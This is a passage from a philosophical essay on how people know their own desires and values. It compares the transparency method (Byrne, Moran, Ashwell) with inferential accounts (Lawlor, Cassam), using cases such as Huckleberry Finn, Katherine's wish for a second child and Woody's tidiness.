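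Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, argues that the exception is too narrow. She judges that having children in a loving and supportive environment is valuable, but finds she has no desire to have any. She doesn't think the childless life she intends to lead is undesirable, since it has much to recommend it. Byrne's exception therefore doesn't apply to her, and by his rule she ought to conclude that she wants children. Ashwell also thinks the exception gets the order of self-knowledge wrong. If staying on the sofa has nothing to recommend it, the only reason Byrne could give for staying is that he doesn't want to go cycling, so he must know what he wants before he knows what he intends. This second objection seems weaker, because a miserable person can stay where he is without reasoning his way to it. But the example about children is hard to answer, and it is closer to a question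 about values than the examples about restaurants or bicycles are.

People can also want something without judging it desirable, as when someone wants another glass of wine but thinks it would be a bad idea. One could say that she must see something in it, and that "desirable" only means that there is something to be said for an option. *Knowing Our Desires*, an earlier conference version of Ashwell's argument, points out that this makes the first problem worse. Its example is burning precious family photographs on a cold night. There is something to be said for it, since they would keep one warm, but hardly anyone wants to do it.

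Roche instead makes the standard stricter by having the person ask whether something would be desirable all things considered. He likes music and knows a great teacher, but he has little time and a bad back, and he prefers string instruments to brass. He judges that learning the tuba would be undesirable on balance, and correctly concludes that he doesn't want to. This solves the photographs case but makes the wine case a problem again. Roche's own hard case is Sinclair, who has decided that he urgently needs to give up smoking but keeps glancing at the handbag where a colleague keeps her cigarettes. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge and not a desire. If that doesn't work, he says, Sinclair can still learn that he wants a cigarette from his behaviour, his anxiety and the images of cigarettes that fill his mind, and this evidence can override the answer he gets by looking outward.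 That is a sensible account of Sinclair, but it means that a person finds out what he wants by observing himself when his evaluation and desire diverge.

Ashwell proposes that people who want to keep looking outward should go by how valuable things appear to them, not by how valuable they judge them to be. The two can differ, as in an optical illusion where someone who has measured two lines knows they are equal but still sees one as longer. A dentist can convince a patient that flossing is worthwhile without making it look attractive, and the patient knows that he doesn't want to floss. A hobby someone used to love may seem dull for the moment, although she remembers why it was good. An extra glass of wine can look good to someone who judges that drinking it would be a bad idea.

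This fits the examples much better than Byrne's rule does, but Ashwell admits that it makes the method less economical. It requires a capacity to see things as valuable, and probably a causal connection from desires to appearances, so that wanting something makes it look good. The conference version was more pessimistic. People can like something without feeling motivated to get it, and appearances of value seem to go with liking. To know whether we feel drawn to an object, we have to attend to the pull as well as to the object, or "keep one eye on ourselves", as the talk puts it. The talk also cites research on young children, who understand at about two and a half that different people want different things, well before they contrast their own beliefs with other people's. If children learned about their own desires by seeing desirability as a plain feature of objects, we would expect them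 to assume that everyone wants what they want.

### How closely judgement and motivation must go together

The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen argues that the transparency method works for desire only if evaluative judgement is tied to motivation. Some such tie seems necessary. If people's views about what is good had no connection with what moved them, a person's judgement that a bike ride would be desirable would be no better a guide to their desires than their judgement that it would take two hours.

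It is less clear how strong the tie has to be. Perhaps judging something good necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational person. The man on the sofa would then be irrational or depressed, much as Moran would expect. But a looser connection might be enough. Byrne says only that desires tend to line up with evaluations, and Roche suggests that they do so because they often have the same causes. His interest in puzzles about personal identity makes him want to watch the TV series *Severance*, and it also makes him think that watching it would be a good way to spend the evening. He adds that mismatches attract attention partly because they are uncommon, and that nobody remarks on a father who wants his children to be healthy and thinks their health desirable. Roche concedes that none of this proves there is enough agreement between desires and evaluations.

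If the connection is only a regularity, it may be much stronger for some desires than for others. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus gives an example where it looks very strong. He divides the breakfast bacon between his children with a ruler because he thinks an even split is fair. He knows that he wants to divide it evenly because he knows that he has judged it right. But Marcus thinks that for desires connected with pleasure, transparency is "a dead end". He imagines Issa, who is hungry and doesn't know what for. Her roommate tells her that she wants ice cream, because whenever Issa asks this question and eats ice cream, she is glad she did. Issa may now know what she wants, but she is acting on advice. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream and goes straight to the freezer. Marcus thinks that inferring her desire from "ice cream tastes good" would leave her in the same position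 as on the first night, because she would still lack the pleasure of imagining the ice cream.

Cortés Bau (2024), in *Transparent Desires and the Uniformity of Self-Knowledge*, sets three requirements for an outward-looking account of how we know our desires. It must explain why its results are trustworthy, use a question about the world, and cover every type of desire. He argues that none of the leading proposals, including Byrne's, meets all three. The third requirement matters only to someone who wants to explain all self-knowledge in one way. A person trying to find out what she values could use a method that worked for a desire for fairness but not for a desire for ice cream, as long as she could tell which desires it worked for.

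### "Is it valuable?"

The obvious question to ask instead of "Do I value this?" is "Is this valuable?" This may work quite well for values like fairness, which depend a good deal on judgement. But people who rely on this question would credit themselves with too many values. The nurse would say that patient care is valuable, but so would an accountant with no inclination towards nursing. Similarly, someone can admire the Icelandic sagas but have no urge to read one. The question may be more useful for ruling values out, though it would mislead Rafael, who thinks football is worthless but seems to value it anyway.

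Part of the trouble is that valuing is a lasting state. *A Puzzle about Desire* (Peterson, 2017) explains why it is hard to have special first-person knowledge of any disposition. To know that she has one, a person has to know what she would do or feel in certain circumstances, and she may have to infer this from her past behavior, as anyone else could. If valuing patient care includes being disposed to feel its loss, then the nurse needs to know how she would feel in an office with no patients, and she can't learn that by considering the merits of patient care.

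The method also gives the wrong result in cases of love. A father values his daughter far more than he values the girl next door, but if someone asked him whether his daughter was worth more, he would say no. By the method, he should conclude that he values the two girls equally, which is false. He could say that he finds his relationship with his daughter valuable. But the neighbour has an equally valuable relationship with his own daughter, and the father doesn't care about that one in anything like the same way. The father's greater care for his daughter isn't a response to greater value, and he doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

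Even when the question picks out the right things, it doesn't show how much each one counts. Byrne's account covers wanting but not preference, so it allows a person to want both the sushi and the curry but doesn't determine which she wants more. The AI assistant asked the nurse for that kind of comparison. She could ask whether patient care is more valuable than income, and perhaps it is, but many people who believe this would not accept a ten per cent pay cut to spend more time with patients. Asking for an all-things-considered judgement doesn't remove the problem, because she has to weigh the considerations to reach one. The weights come at least partly from the person judging. Roche grants that he might judge the tuba differently if he didn't prefer strings, because he would then weigh the considerations differently.

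### Creating the attitude instead of reporting it

Brie Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, raises a different objection, which applies even when judgement and attitude agree. Suppose someone asks whether you believe it is raining, and you look out of the window, see rain and say yes. Your answer is true by the time you give it. But you may have had no belief about it when you heard the question, in which case looking out of the window produced the belief you report. Gertler compares this with finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You will get a true answer, but you won't learn whether they were wiggling before you tried.

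One could avoid forming a new belief by refusing to collect new evidence. Most people have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, for example, but they can work out the answer from what they already know about the moon. Gertler replies that someone who restricts herself in this way is no longer just looking at the world. She compares such a person to a diner who has to say whether he can recognise, in a mirrored wall, the person sitting behind him. He is interested in the person, but he has to keep looking at the mirror, because if he turns round he can no longer answer the question. So to find out what she already believed, a person has to consult the contents of her own mind, because simply looking at the world may give her a new belief.

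The problem can arise without any new information. Gertler imagines Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, even though his financial prospects are poor. When someone asks about the future of the relationship, Lucy happens to be worried about money, so his prospects come to mind first and she says she doubts they will ever marry. Her reasons for thinking they would marry may be much stronger, but they are harder to put into words. After saying this, she may begin to change her mind.

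Gertler's argument is about belief and needs some adjustment for values. A belief about the rain can begin in a second, but valuing something takes longer because it involves feelings and habits. If the nurse didn't already value patient care, five minutes of thinking about patients probably won't change that. But it could easily lead her to a new judgement that patient care matters most, which she then mistakes for a value she has held for years. The method would then have created only one ingredient of the value, along with a false impression that she had the rest. Edward Mark reaches a compatible conclusion about belief in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA. He thinks the method can reveal beliefs in the sense of commitments but fails outright for beliefs in the sense of dispositions.

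Moran needn't regard any of this as a defect, since someone who asks what to care about isn't asking what she cared about last week. It matters more to anyone who, like Byrne, treats looking outward as a way to discover what one values. A judgement the nurse formed a minute ago may be just what she needs to decide whether to take the management post, as long as it lasts, but it may mislead her if she is trying to understand why she changed jobs three times.

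### "Is it worth caring about for me?"

Several of these problems seem to arise because the question "Is it valuable?" leaves out the person asking. A natural fix is to ask whether the thing is worth caring about *for me*. The admirer of the sagas can say they are splendid but not for her. The father can say his daughter is worth his special care because she is his daughter, without thinking she is worth more than other children. The nurse can ask how much weight patient care should have in her own life, given her debts and eleven years of experience, rather than in human life generally.

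Whether this still counts as looking at the world depends on which facts "for me" brings in. The father relies on a fact about himself, but he can know that he is her father without examining his feelings or behaviour, and Ashwell's definition of transparency excludes attention only to one's mental states and behaviour. The nurse's debts are likewise facts about her bank account. In both cases, the repair keeps to the spirit of the method.

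Other facts are harder to classify. Marcus objects to Byrne that someone who wants ice cream because it tastes good means that it tastes good to her, not to competent judges, so her premise refers to her own mind. Roche replies to this sort of worry that if he mentions his preference for strings while considering the tuba, his conclusion is still about learning the tuba, not about his mind. Similarly, someone can judge that a bridge is unsafe partly because she feels afraid when she crosses it, and her judgement is still about the bridge. Roche adds that the reasoning isn't circular as long as the preference isn't the desire he is trying to discover, and that he may have learned of the preference by looking outward.

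This works fairly well for the tuba, but less well for values. When the nurse asks whether patient care is worth caring about for her, the relevant considerations include whether the work absorbs her, whether she goes home troubled when a patient is doing badly, and whether she would miss it. If valuing consists partly in such feelings, as Scheffler and Helm think, then the answers are part of what she set out to discover. If the work absorbs her, she can treat that as a reason to give it a central place in her life. But it is also evidence that the work already has one, and she learned it by noticing how she reacts.

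She could leave her feelings out and consider only her circumstances, her obligations and what the patients need. Her answer would then be about the world, but might not match what she cares about. Martin, the executive, can ask whether his children are worth caring about for him in particular. He will answer without hesitation that they are, because he is their father and they are growing up quickly, but he still finds an evening at home a chore.

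## Attitudes that do not follow one's judgement

Martin is sure that his children deserve his time, but evenings at home still bore him. His boredom is a recalcitrant attitude, one that persists although it conflicts with the person's considered judgement. An alienated attitude is one that a person knows they have but can't speak for as their own. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. Moran describes being ashamed of a desire because its object is trivial and disgusting, while still acknowledging it as his own. That desire is recalcitrant but not alienated. A man might learn from his therapist that he envies his sister, without ever having decided whether her life is enviable. His envy is alienated, but it doesn't conflict with any judgement of his.

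Both limit what deliberation can tell people about their values. When Martin asks what he should care about, he arrives at a judgement, but that judgement doesn't control his boredom. He will leave the boredom out of his answer unless he also notices how his evenings go. The envious man may know a great deal about his envy, but he didn't discover it by thinking about his sister, and he won't find out that way when it has gone. His word that he feels it carries no more weight than his therapist's.

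### Four cases

*Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind* (Doyle 2019) illustrates recalcitrant attitudes with Doyle's own fear of flying. Doyle often feels afraid as a plane takes off, despite knowing that flying is far safer than many things people do every day without worrying. Doyle rejects the fear and wishes it would go away. Yet the fear makes some sense from Doyle's point of view, because during take-off Doyle feels compelled to think that flying is dangerous. A passenger like this doesn't have to look at their sweating hands to know that they are afraid. They also don't find out by weighing the reasons, since that would lead them to conclude that there was nothing to fear. On Doyle's account, first-person knowledge of an attitude requires finding it intelligible from one's own point of view, but not endorsing it. This seems to apply to caring as well. A woman may judge that her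 mother's opinion of her housekeeping doesn't matter, mind it anyway, and be able to say at once what about it hurts.

The second case is close to Moran's woman in analysis. A patient accepts on her therapist's word that she is angry with her dead father for abandoning her, although she doesn't think he abandoned anybody. Unlike the frightened passenger, she can't enter into the attitude at all. Nothing in her own thinking supports the anger, but Moran argues that this is not enough reason for her to stop attributing it to herself. On his view, her avowal is only one piece of evidence among many, and she would need a reason to let it outweigh the rest.

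The philosopher Georges Rey describes a similar person, an "educated neurotic" who knows enough psychology to correctly attribute a repressed resentment to himself. Rey thinks that such people have two kinds of attitude, the ones they avow and the ones that explain their behaviour, much as the word "jade" covers two different stones. Moran objects that the two attitudes would then no longer conflict, whereas the patient's trouble is that she both does and doesn't hold her father's death against him. The same objection applies to giving the nurse one set of avowed values and another set of behavioural ones. Her yes to the AI assistant and her overtime record would then concern different things, and she would have nothing to reconcile.

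Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, describes someone who knows that race should make no difference but "does not feel it". Such a man might hire fairly and argue sincerely for equal treatment, but find that news of a death moves him less when the victim is of another race. If he asks himself whether racial equality is worth caring about, he will say yes, and that answer guides much of what he does. He has the belief that Scheffler's account of valuing requires, and he habitually treats equality as a reason, but he lacks some of the emotions that the account also requires. He would therefore overstate how much he values equality if he relied on deliberation alone. He may also lack some understanding, since Taylor holds that emotions include a grasp of what matters in a situation.

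Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, makes the opposite mistake. Huck is a white boy from the slave-owning South who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. He believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him wrongs her. He resolves to report Jim and paddles off to do it. But when two armed men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white, and afterwards reproaches himself for being weak.

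In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett reads Huck's failure to turn Jim in as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Huck has only feelings to set against his principles, and Bennett concludes that people should sometimes check their principles against their sympathies. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). During the journey he has come to see Jim as a person with hopes and fears much like his own, and she thinks this stops him, although he couldn't offer it as a reason. If she is right, Huck could have learned more about his values from what he did than from deliberating about what to do.

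### Failures, and what counts as normal

A defender of the deliberative view can reply that these are all failures, and that people recognise them as failures because they know what the normal case is like. Moran replies to Komarine Romdenh-Romluc that when first-person authority over an ordinary attitude lapses, people generally assume that the attitude is in some way irrational. Even an irrational fear seems to support him. The passenger's fear conflicts with the safety statistics, as a headache during take-off would not, only because the fear also concerns whether flying is dangerous. The question "Is there anything to be feared?" therefore still applies to the fear, even if the answer doesn't remove it. If the airline turned out to have been hiding engine failures, the passenger could say that the fear had been right.

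Jonathan Way objects that people can have ordinary self-knowledge of irrational attitudes that aren't transparent, and that some rational attitudes aren't transparent either. Germein, in *Two objections to Moran's transparency account*, replies that Way overlooks the difference between ordinary and evidence-based self-knowledge. This reply works well for the patient, who knows of her anger only from evidence. The passenger is harder to classify, because they don't need evidence to know of their fear, but they also wouldn't discover it by judging how dangerous flying is. If one says that the fear matches how dangerous flying *appears* during take-off, much as Ashwell proposed for desire, then the passenger's knowledge no longer depends on their having made up their mind.

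Huck's case raises a different difficulty, because his judgement is mistaken. Moran allows for such mistakes. In his example, a man has never put into words his sense that his brother is their parents' favourite, although it shows in how he thinks and behaves, and he would sincerely deny it if asked. Moran says the denial may be what needs correcting. So a defender of the deliberative view doesn't have to accept whatever a person avows. They can hold that Huck would be better off if he could avow his concern for Jim, which seems true. But the view doesn't much help Huck discover that concern, because at the time his deliberation leads him away from it.

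Russell (2017), in *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics*, doubts that being partly unknown to oneself is always a failure. She discusses Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, which opens with a couple describing themselves to an interviewer. Johan confidently lists his qualities, while Marianne struggles to say anything. Years later, after they have separated, she reads to him from her diary that she has no idea who she is. She smiles and seems almost relieved, but he has fallen asleep. By the end of the film he is less sure of himself, which Russell regards as moral progress. She argues that there is more to a person than they could or should avow. The film makes it believable that Johan's certainty was a fault, since it made him a poor listener. It is weaker evidence that self-ignorance is good, because he could have held his opinions of himself more loosely and still tried to find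 out whether they were true.

### Reflection, will and passivity

Other critics think that the deliberative view misdescribes even unproblematic attitudes. Taylor Carman objects in *First persons* (2003) that Moran consistently treats first-person attitudes as attitudes of reflection or deliberation. He finds this both implausible and unnecessary for Moran's main conclusion, which is that people have distinct but connected first-person and third-person perspectives on themselves. The objection is fairly friendly, since accepting it would let Moran say that Huck's concern for Jim belongs to Huck's own point of view even though Huck didn't arrive at it by reflection.

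In *The Mud of Experience and Kinds of Awareness*, Corbí (2007) criticizes Moran for leaving the passions outside the self, and supports the criticism by distinguishing two ways of being passive. In "low passivity" a person gives in to a passion and is diminished by it, as the gambler is. In "receptive passivity" a person follows something that has an order of its own, such as a mathematical proof, and is enlarged by it. One of Corbí's examples is the drawing that can be seen as either an old woman or a young one. Someone who sees only the old woman won't find the young one by staring harder, but may find her by looking away and coming back, or by letting a friend point out that the large nose could be a cheek.

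The man in Taylor's example probably can't come to feel that race makes no difference just by resolving to feel it. But he can pay attention to particular people and let others point out what he has been missing, and the feeling may come. For Corbí, this would be part of deliberation, not a way of managing himself from outside. He thinks that the theoretical attitude has only a marginal place in a healthy life, and that a person who has to treat their own passions as facts to work around is already fragmented. In a later article, *Self-Knowledge, Deliberation, and the Fruit of Satan* (2016), he argues that deliberation itself has to include a kind of self-observation. This makes deliberation better at reaching recalcitrant feelings, but it loses the sharp contrast with observation that Moran began with.

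Carlos Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, points out that people know many of their beliefs immediately, without having deliberated about them, and often couldn't say what their reasons are. Moran can answer that these beliefs are still open to deliberation. Moya replies that deliberation which never took place can't explain knowledge a person already has. She could hardly review a belief unless she already knew she held it.

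Moya sees a problem for the deliberative account even where someone did deliberate. If people know their conclusions by knowing their reasons, and those reasons are other beliefs of theirs, then the account assumes some self-knowledge in order to explain the rest. One could reply that a person's reason is a fact, such as that it is raining, and not the belief that it is raining. Moya answers that the rain can serve as a reason only for someone who takes it to be raining, so the account still assumes that people know what they believe. This last step is doubtful, because people can rely on a belief without knowing that they have it.

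Moya sets desires aside for lack of space, but his point about undeliberated attitudes seems even stronger for values. A woman who has loved her garden for forty years may never have concluded that gardening was worth caring about, and she doesn't need to do so now to know that she loves it. Moya would like Moran to accept that someone can take a theoretical stance towards her own mind without being alienated from it. The woman could then observe how much she misses the garden in winter and still express her love of it as her own. He admits that someone would have to explain what this stance is and how it is possible.

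### Whether a disowned attitude can be a value

The passenger's fear of flying may express a value, such as caring about staying alive, but it isn't itself a value. Huck's concern for Jim is a better candidate, because it lasts, it changes what he does, and acting against it hurts him. The only apparent evidence against counting it as a value is that he disowns it. But readers may be too quick to credit him with it, since in experiments on the "true self" people tend to see whatever they morally approve of in someone as the real person.

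A less attractive example comes from Murray's *Hijacking Reason* (2017). Murray argues that some implicit attitudes, which are mostly unconscious associations, are forms of caring, but that many simply "hijack" a person's reasoning. For example, people tend to recommend white applicants for college more often than black ones. If the white applicant has better grades and the black applicant has better test scores, they tend to rank grades as more important, and they reverse the ranking when the qualifications are swapped. A bias like this works through a person's deliberation even though it conflicts with what they care about.

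Other implicit attitudes link something to the person's sense of self, so that their self-esteem rises and falls with it. Murray compares two versions of a case in which a police officer, who sincerely believes in racial equality, shoots someone because of an implicit racial bias. In one, the bias is tied to the officer's sense of self, and shooting the man makes him unconsciously feel satisfied and superior. In the other, the bias is not tied to his sense of self, and he has no such feelings. Murray thinks the first officer is considerably more to blame, because his bias makes him vulnerable to gains and losses, which Frankfurt takes to be the mark of caring. Murray adds that attitudes tied to the self fit together better than other associations, since a person who identified with two feuding families would keep losing whichever side won.

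Murray cites an experiment by Fein and Spencer (1997) to support the link with self-worth. People who were told they had done badly on an intelligence test became more likely to attribute stereotypical traits to a gay man. Murray also argues that anyone who denies that the first officer is responsible must say the same of Huck, whose good deed didn't come from his avowed values either.

The two cases may not be so alike. On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves credit because he responds to facts about Jim, even though he can't state them as reasons, whereas Murray accepts that the associations he describes tend not to respond to reasons. The officer may also care only about his own standing, with the bias as a means to it. By Kubala's test, he values the supposed superiority of his race only as a means if he would give it up without a sense of loss once a promotion made him feel just as good about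 himself. But he might feel the loss even though he avows equality. If he would, his bias has at least part of what makes up valuing, and he can't remove it from his values just by disowning it.

### Freedom through finding a cause

Spinoza held that a passion stops being a passion as soon as a person forms a clear idea of it. Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, thinks this is too optimistic, because someone can learn about an infantile desire and still have it. But she also thinks recent philosophers, including Moran, have undervalued what people gain by learning facts about their own minds.

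In Lawlor's example, Owen comes away from a conversation irritated, keeps replaying his colleague's posture and tone, and concludes that he believes the colleague was dismissive. He bases this conclusion partly on what the colleague did and partly on his own reactions, which such a belief would explain. If he couldn't find anything dismissive in the colleague's behaviour, he might say only that he had felt dismissed and didn't know why.

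Cora has every reason to think that blue-eyed people are as intelligent as brown-eyed people, and if she went by those reasons she would say that she believes it. But she reacts badly to blue-eyed people and tends to treat them as inferior. Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar case, a professor who sincerely defends the equality of the sexes but treats women as less intelligent. Lawlor argues that Cora believes blue-eyed people are inferior, and that she can discover this only by asking what causes her reactions. The cause is the belief itself, and Cora doesn't need to know where she picked it up.

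If Cora double-checks a blue-eyed colleague's arithmetic, that counts against the objection that she has only a feeling of dislike, since dislike alone wouldn't explain the checking. Lawlor's argument also doesn't require every such diagnosis to be right, because it depends only on the claim that going over her reasons again won't reveal the prejudice, and may even hide it. The more Cora thinks about why blue-eyed people are equally intelligent, the surer she may become that she already believes it.

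Once Cora can say "I believe that blue-eyed people are inferior" as a report, she can ask whether anything supports the belief. This is hard because people badly want to see themselves as reasonable. She may be tempted to invent reasons for the prejudice, or she may go out of her way to be kind to blue-eyed people and so produce evidence that she isn't prejudiced. Lawlor thinks Cora has to resist siding completely with either her inner critic, who can't admit to having such a belief, or the believer, who sees nothing wrong with it. She gains the freedom to question the belief, but it doesn't simply go away, and she may have to work against it for years.

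Moran could accept most of this and add that Cora won't be fully free until thinking about blue-eyed people is enough to change how she regards them. The two kinds of freedom can be far apart. The patient who is angry with her father has been able to question her anger ever since she accepted it, and she is still angry. But she is better placed than before she knew about it, when she might have taken the anger out on her husband and thought he deserved it. Martin might likewise ask what explains his boredom at home. If he finds that he resents being needed, he has something specific to think about, which he wouldn't have got from telling himself again that his children matter.

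## The inferential view: working out one's values from evidence

Lawlor thinks people often learn about their ordinary, conscious desires by looking for the causes of their reactions, as people with hidden prejudices need to do. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep when she is startled to hear the words "Have another" in her head. She realises that she has been thinking on and off about a second child, but she can't tell whether she has just heard an instruction, a question or an answer. If it was an answer, it doesn't feel decisive.

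Katherine has to decide whether to have another child, all things considered. She would also like to know whether she wants one, because the words "I want another child" may express a desire that deserves some weight in her decision, or they may be a stray thought.

### Katherine's evidence

Katherine starts to notice her internal promptings, the passing feelings, images, memories and thoughts that can be evidence of a standing attitude. While putting away clothes that no longer fit her son, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy.

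Katherine may then provisionally attribute the desire to herself, saying "I think I want another", and see whether this "sticks". If it does, she feels settled. But it may well not stick yet, because she has felt wistful about her son's growing up for months, and these feelings could just be more of the same. She could stop there and say that she doesn't know or is ambivalent. Lawlor thinks neither answer tends to last. If Katherine never has a second child, she will be tempted to say that she wanted one but not enough. If she says she is ambivalent, someone will ask which she wants more.

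If she still feels that there is an answer, she can use her imagination more deliberately. She asks herself why she keeps thinking about this, replays the scenes and fills in their details. She may notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and then find herself imagining that he could stay this age for ever. She may then conclude that she wants to have him all over again rather than have a second child. Or she may imagine getting up at night to feed a crying newborn and find that she enjoys dwelling even on this, which makes it more likely that she wants another child.

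Katherine reaches her conclusion by inference to the best explanation. She asks what is making her think these thoughts, not what it would be reasonable for someone in her position to want. She also has to explain many things together, so if she decides that what she felt about her acquaintance's pregnancy wasn't envy, she has less reason to think she wants another child.

She can't be certain that she is right, but Lawlor describes two typical signs that she is. First, the desire explains why her mind is so full of these images. Second, the images change once she attributes the desire to herself. She starts to feel hope or exhilaration, and instead of asking "Do I want this?" she asks "How might we?" Feeling comfortable with an answer isn't enough, because some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it.

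The change in her feelings is ambiguous, however, because someone who had just decided to have a child would also feel hopeful and start making plans. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Cassam on inferentialism*, a handout for a class at MIT, suggest that Katherine's evidence might bear on what she should want, rather than reveal a desire she already has. Enjoying the thought of night feeds is a reason to have a baby as well as a sign of wanting one. But this suggestion works less well for the version in which she wants to have her son all over again. She could hardly have formed that desire by weighing reasons, since she knows that nobody can have the same child twice.

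### Why Lawlor calls it an accomplishment

Lawlor calls Katherine's knowledge a cognitive accomplishment. Katherine infers that she has a desire, which exists whether or not she finds out about it, and she could have failed to do so. Lawlor contrasts this with Moran's view, on which a person who doesn't know what she wants has normally just not made up her mind, and with that of the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who thinks that a rational person with the concept of desire will know what she desires simply because she desires it.

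Shoemaker's test is that a rational person who would say yes to "Shall I give you this?" will also say yes to "Do you want this?" Lawlor imagines someone asking Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" To answer, Katherine would have to pay attention to the images and feelings that the question provoked, and interpret them. Lawlor admits that people seem to know without inquiry that they want a cold drink or want to get over the flu. She also allows that people can learn what they want in other ways, as when someone hears unexpected news and realises from her disappointment that she had wanted something.

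She argues against Moran that knowing what one wants is distinct from knowing what to want. Katherine can set aside whether she can afford a second child and still ask whether she wants one, or whether the idea attracts her only because other people expect it. She might find that she has been pursuing something for years without wanting it. These points seem right about desire, but Moran could accept most of them and still deny that Katherine's discovery gives her everything people ordinarily have when they know what they want.

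Lawlor's argument concerns wanting, and valuing is more than wanting. In one way her method should work better for values, because something a person has cared about for years will have produced many feelings and memories to interpret. But Lawlor tentatively explains why desires produce images by suggesting that people have limited attention, so they are more likely to act on a desire if it causes images that hold their attention. If that is right, vivid images may be better evidence of urgent desires than of settled values. For example, a man who has always dealt honestly with his customers may hardly ever daydream about honesty.

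### Cassam's theory

Quassim Cassam, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, turned Lawlor's idea into a general theory in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a draft chapter of the book, he defines inferentialism as the view that inference is a key source of people's knowledge of their own standing attitudes. The evidence can be internal, such as judgements, inner speech, dreams and passing feelings, or behavioural. People also need a background theory of what the evidence shows, which they may never have put into words. The conclusion can be wrong if either the evidence or the theory is misleading. A man who believes that love always brings jealousy may notice that he isn't jealous and wrongly conclude that he isn't in love.

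Cassam thinks these inferences are often quick and barely conscious. A diner orders champagne and immediately realises that he wants a vodka martini. He may have changed his mind, or his reaction to ordering may have shown him what he wanted all along. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam extends this to a diner who orders a gin and tonic without hesitating. She may have pictured the drink or remembered enjoying one last night, and inferred from how this made her feel that she wants one now.

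Cassam's claim is bolder than Lawlor's. Gertler's *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans* points out that Lawlor offered Katherine as a counterexample to other philosophers' views, whereas Cassam thinks inference from evidence is the normal way to know one's standing attitudes. One of his arguments is by elimination. Following Paul Boghossian, he says people must know their attitudes by inference, by inner observation or on no basis at all, and he rejects the last two. Byrne and Paul reply that there may be a fourth possibility, a mechanism in the mind that detects attitudes without anything much like observation. Cassam compares such a mechanism to clairvoyance, because its results would come to a person without any effort or awareness of what they were about. His argument is more persuasive for values than for simple beliefs, since it is hard to see how such a mechanism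 could detect a pattern of feeling and conduct that lasts for years.

The theory also implies a modest account of first-person authority. Katherine's best friend, Melissa, may want to know whether Katherine wants another child. Both women have to infer the answer, but Melissa must rely on what Katherine says and does, while Katherine can also draw on her own daydreams and pangs of envy. Cassam (2017) argues in *What asymmetry?* that philosophers have exaggerated the difference between knowing oneself and knowing other people. If he is right, Katherine's word deserves extra weight because she usually has more evidence. Melissa could still be the better judge if she interprets her evidence better.

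### Woody, Benn and Engels

Cassam's fictional character Woody keeps his desk tidy, folds his clothes before bed and quarrels with his teenage children about their bedrooms, which are quite tidy by teenage standards. When he imagines those bedrooms, he feels dismay and irritation. He feels the same when he remembers leaving work yesterday without clearing his desk, and he wants to put that right as soon as possible. He thinks about his less meticulous colleagues and tells himself that if you want something done right, you should do it yourself. From all this he infers that he cares about tidiness and attention to detail.

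Woody needs a further inference to conclude that he is fastidious. The word may never have occurred to him. If it does, he may wonder whether he cares enough about tidiness to count as fastidious, or whether he has obsessive-compulsive disorder. Gertler finds an earlier inference too, since Cassam thinks that Woody has to interpret what he feels before he can call it dismay at a mess. Woody can make a mistake in any of these inferences, so he might be right that he cares about tidiness but wrong about what sort of person this makes him.

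Cassam uses Woody to argue against behaviourism about this kind of self-knowledge, the view that people learn about their characters and values only from what they say and do. An employee who fears his boss might behave just as Woody does, filing and labelling documents carefully, but an untidy desk would bother only Woody. For a similar reason, Cassam thinks that someone like the man in Taylor's example, who treats people fairly but feels less for those of another race, can't settle whether he is a racist by reviewing his conduct.

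Behaviour is still some evidence of what a person values. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubts that character traits exist, partly because of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 65 per cent of the participants were willing to give an unseen "victim" what they took to be a 450-volt shock. Harman thinks the situation, not their character, explains what they did. Cassam answers that Milgram's experiments were extreme, and that no single situation explains why Woody fusses both at home and at work. This reply is reasonable, and it suggests that people should look at their conduct in many settings before drawing conclusions about what they care about.

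Tony Benn's question, "Am I a socialist?", is harder to answer from behaviour than Woody's. On Cassam's account in *Knowing Yourself*, Benn needed to know whether he was disposed to explain history and politics as a socialist would, as well as whether he agreed with socialist doctrines. It is also much less clear what counts as socialist behaviour than what counts as racist behaviour. Friedrich Engels, who co-wrote *The Communist Manifesto*, was fond of drink and high living, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that he wasn't a socialist.

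Anyone who draws a conclusion from Engels's conduct has to assume something about what socialism requires. His wine cellar would count against him if socialism required plain living, but would hardly matter if it required working for a different kind of society. Similarly, the nurse's overtime record counts against her only if a caring nurse in her circumstances would have accepted overtime at the ordinary rate too. Cassam's theory allows for such assumptions because it includes the person's background beliefs. But this also means that someone who wants to think well of himself can adjust what he thinks a value requires until his record no longer counts against him.

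### What Marcel learns from his anguish

Marcel, the narrator of Proust's *Remembrance of Things Past*, compares the mediocre pleasures Albertine gives him with the richer ones she keeps him from, and concludes that he no longer loves her and would be glad if she left. When he hears that she has gone, he feels an anguish he thinks he can't endure for long, and realises that he loves her after all. His mistake is partly the one that Byrne's rule for desire invites, because he took his assessment of life with Albertine to show what he felt about her.

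Nussbaum (1988), in *Love's Knowledge*, uses the episode to criticise what she calls intellectualism, the view that a person can best find out whether he loves someone by examining himself without emotion, as a scientist would. She interprets Marcel's anguish using the Stoic idea of a cataleptic impression, which guarantees its own truth and compels a person to accept it. The Marginalian (2017) quotes her description of such an impression coming to Marcel "unbidden, unannounced, uncontrolled".

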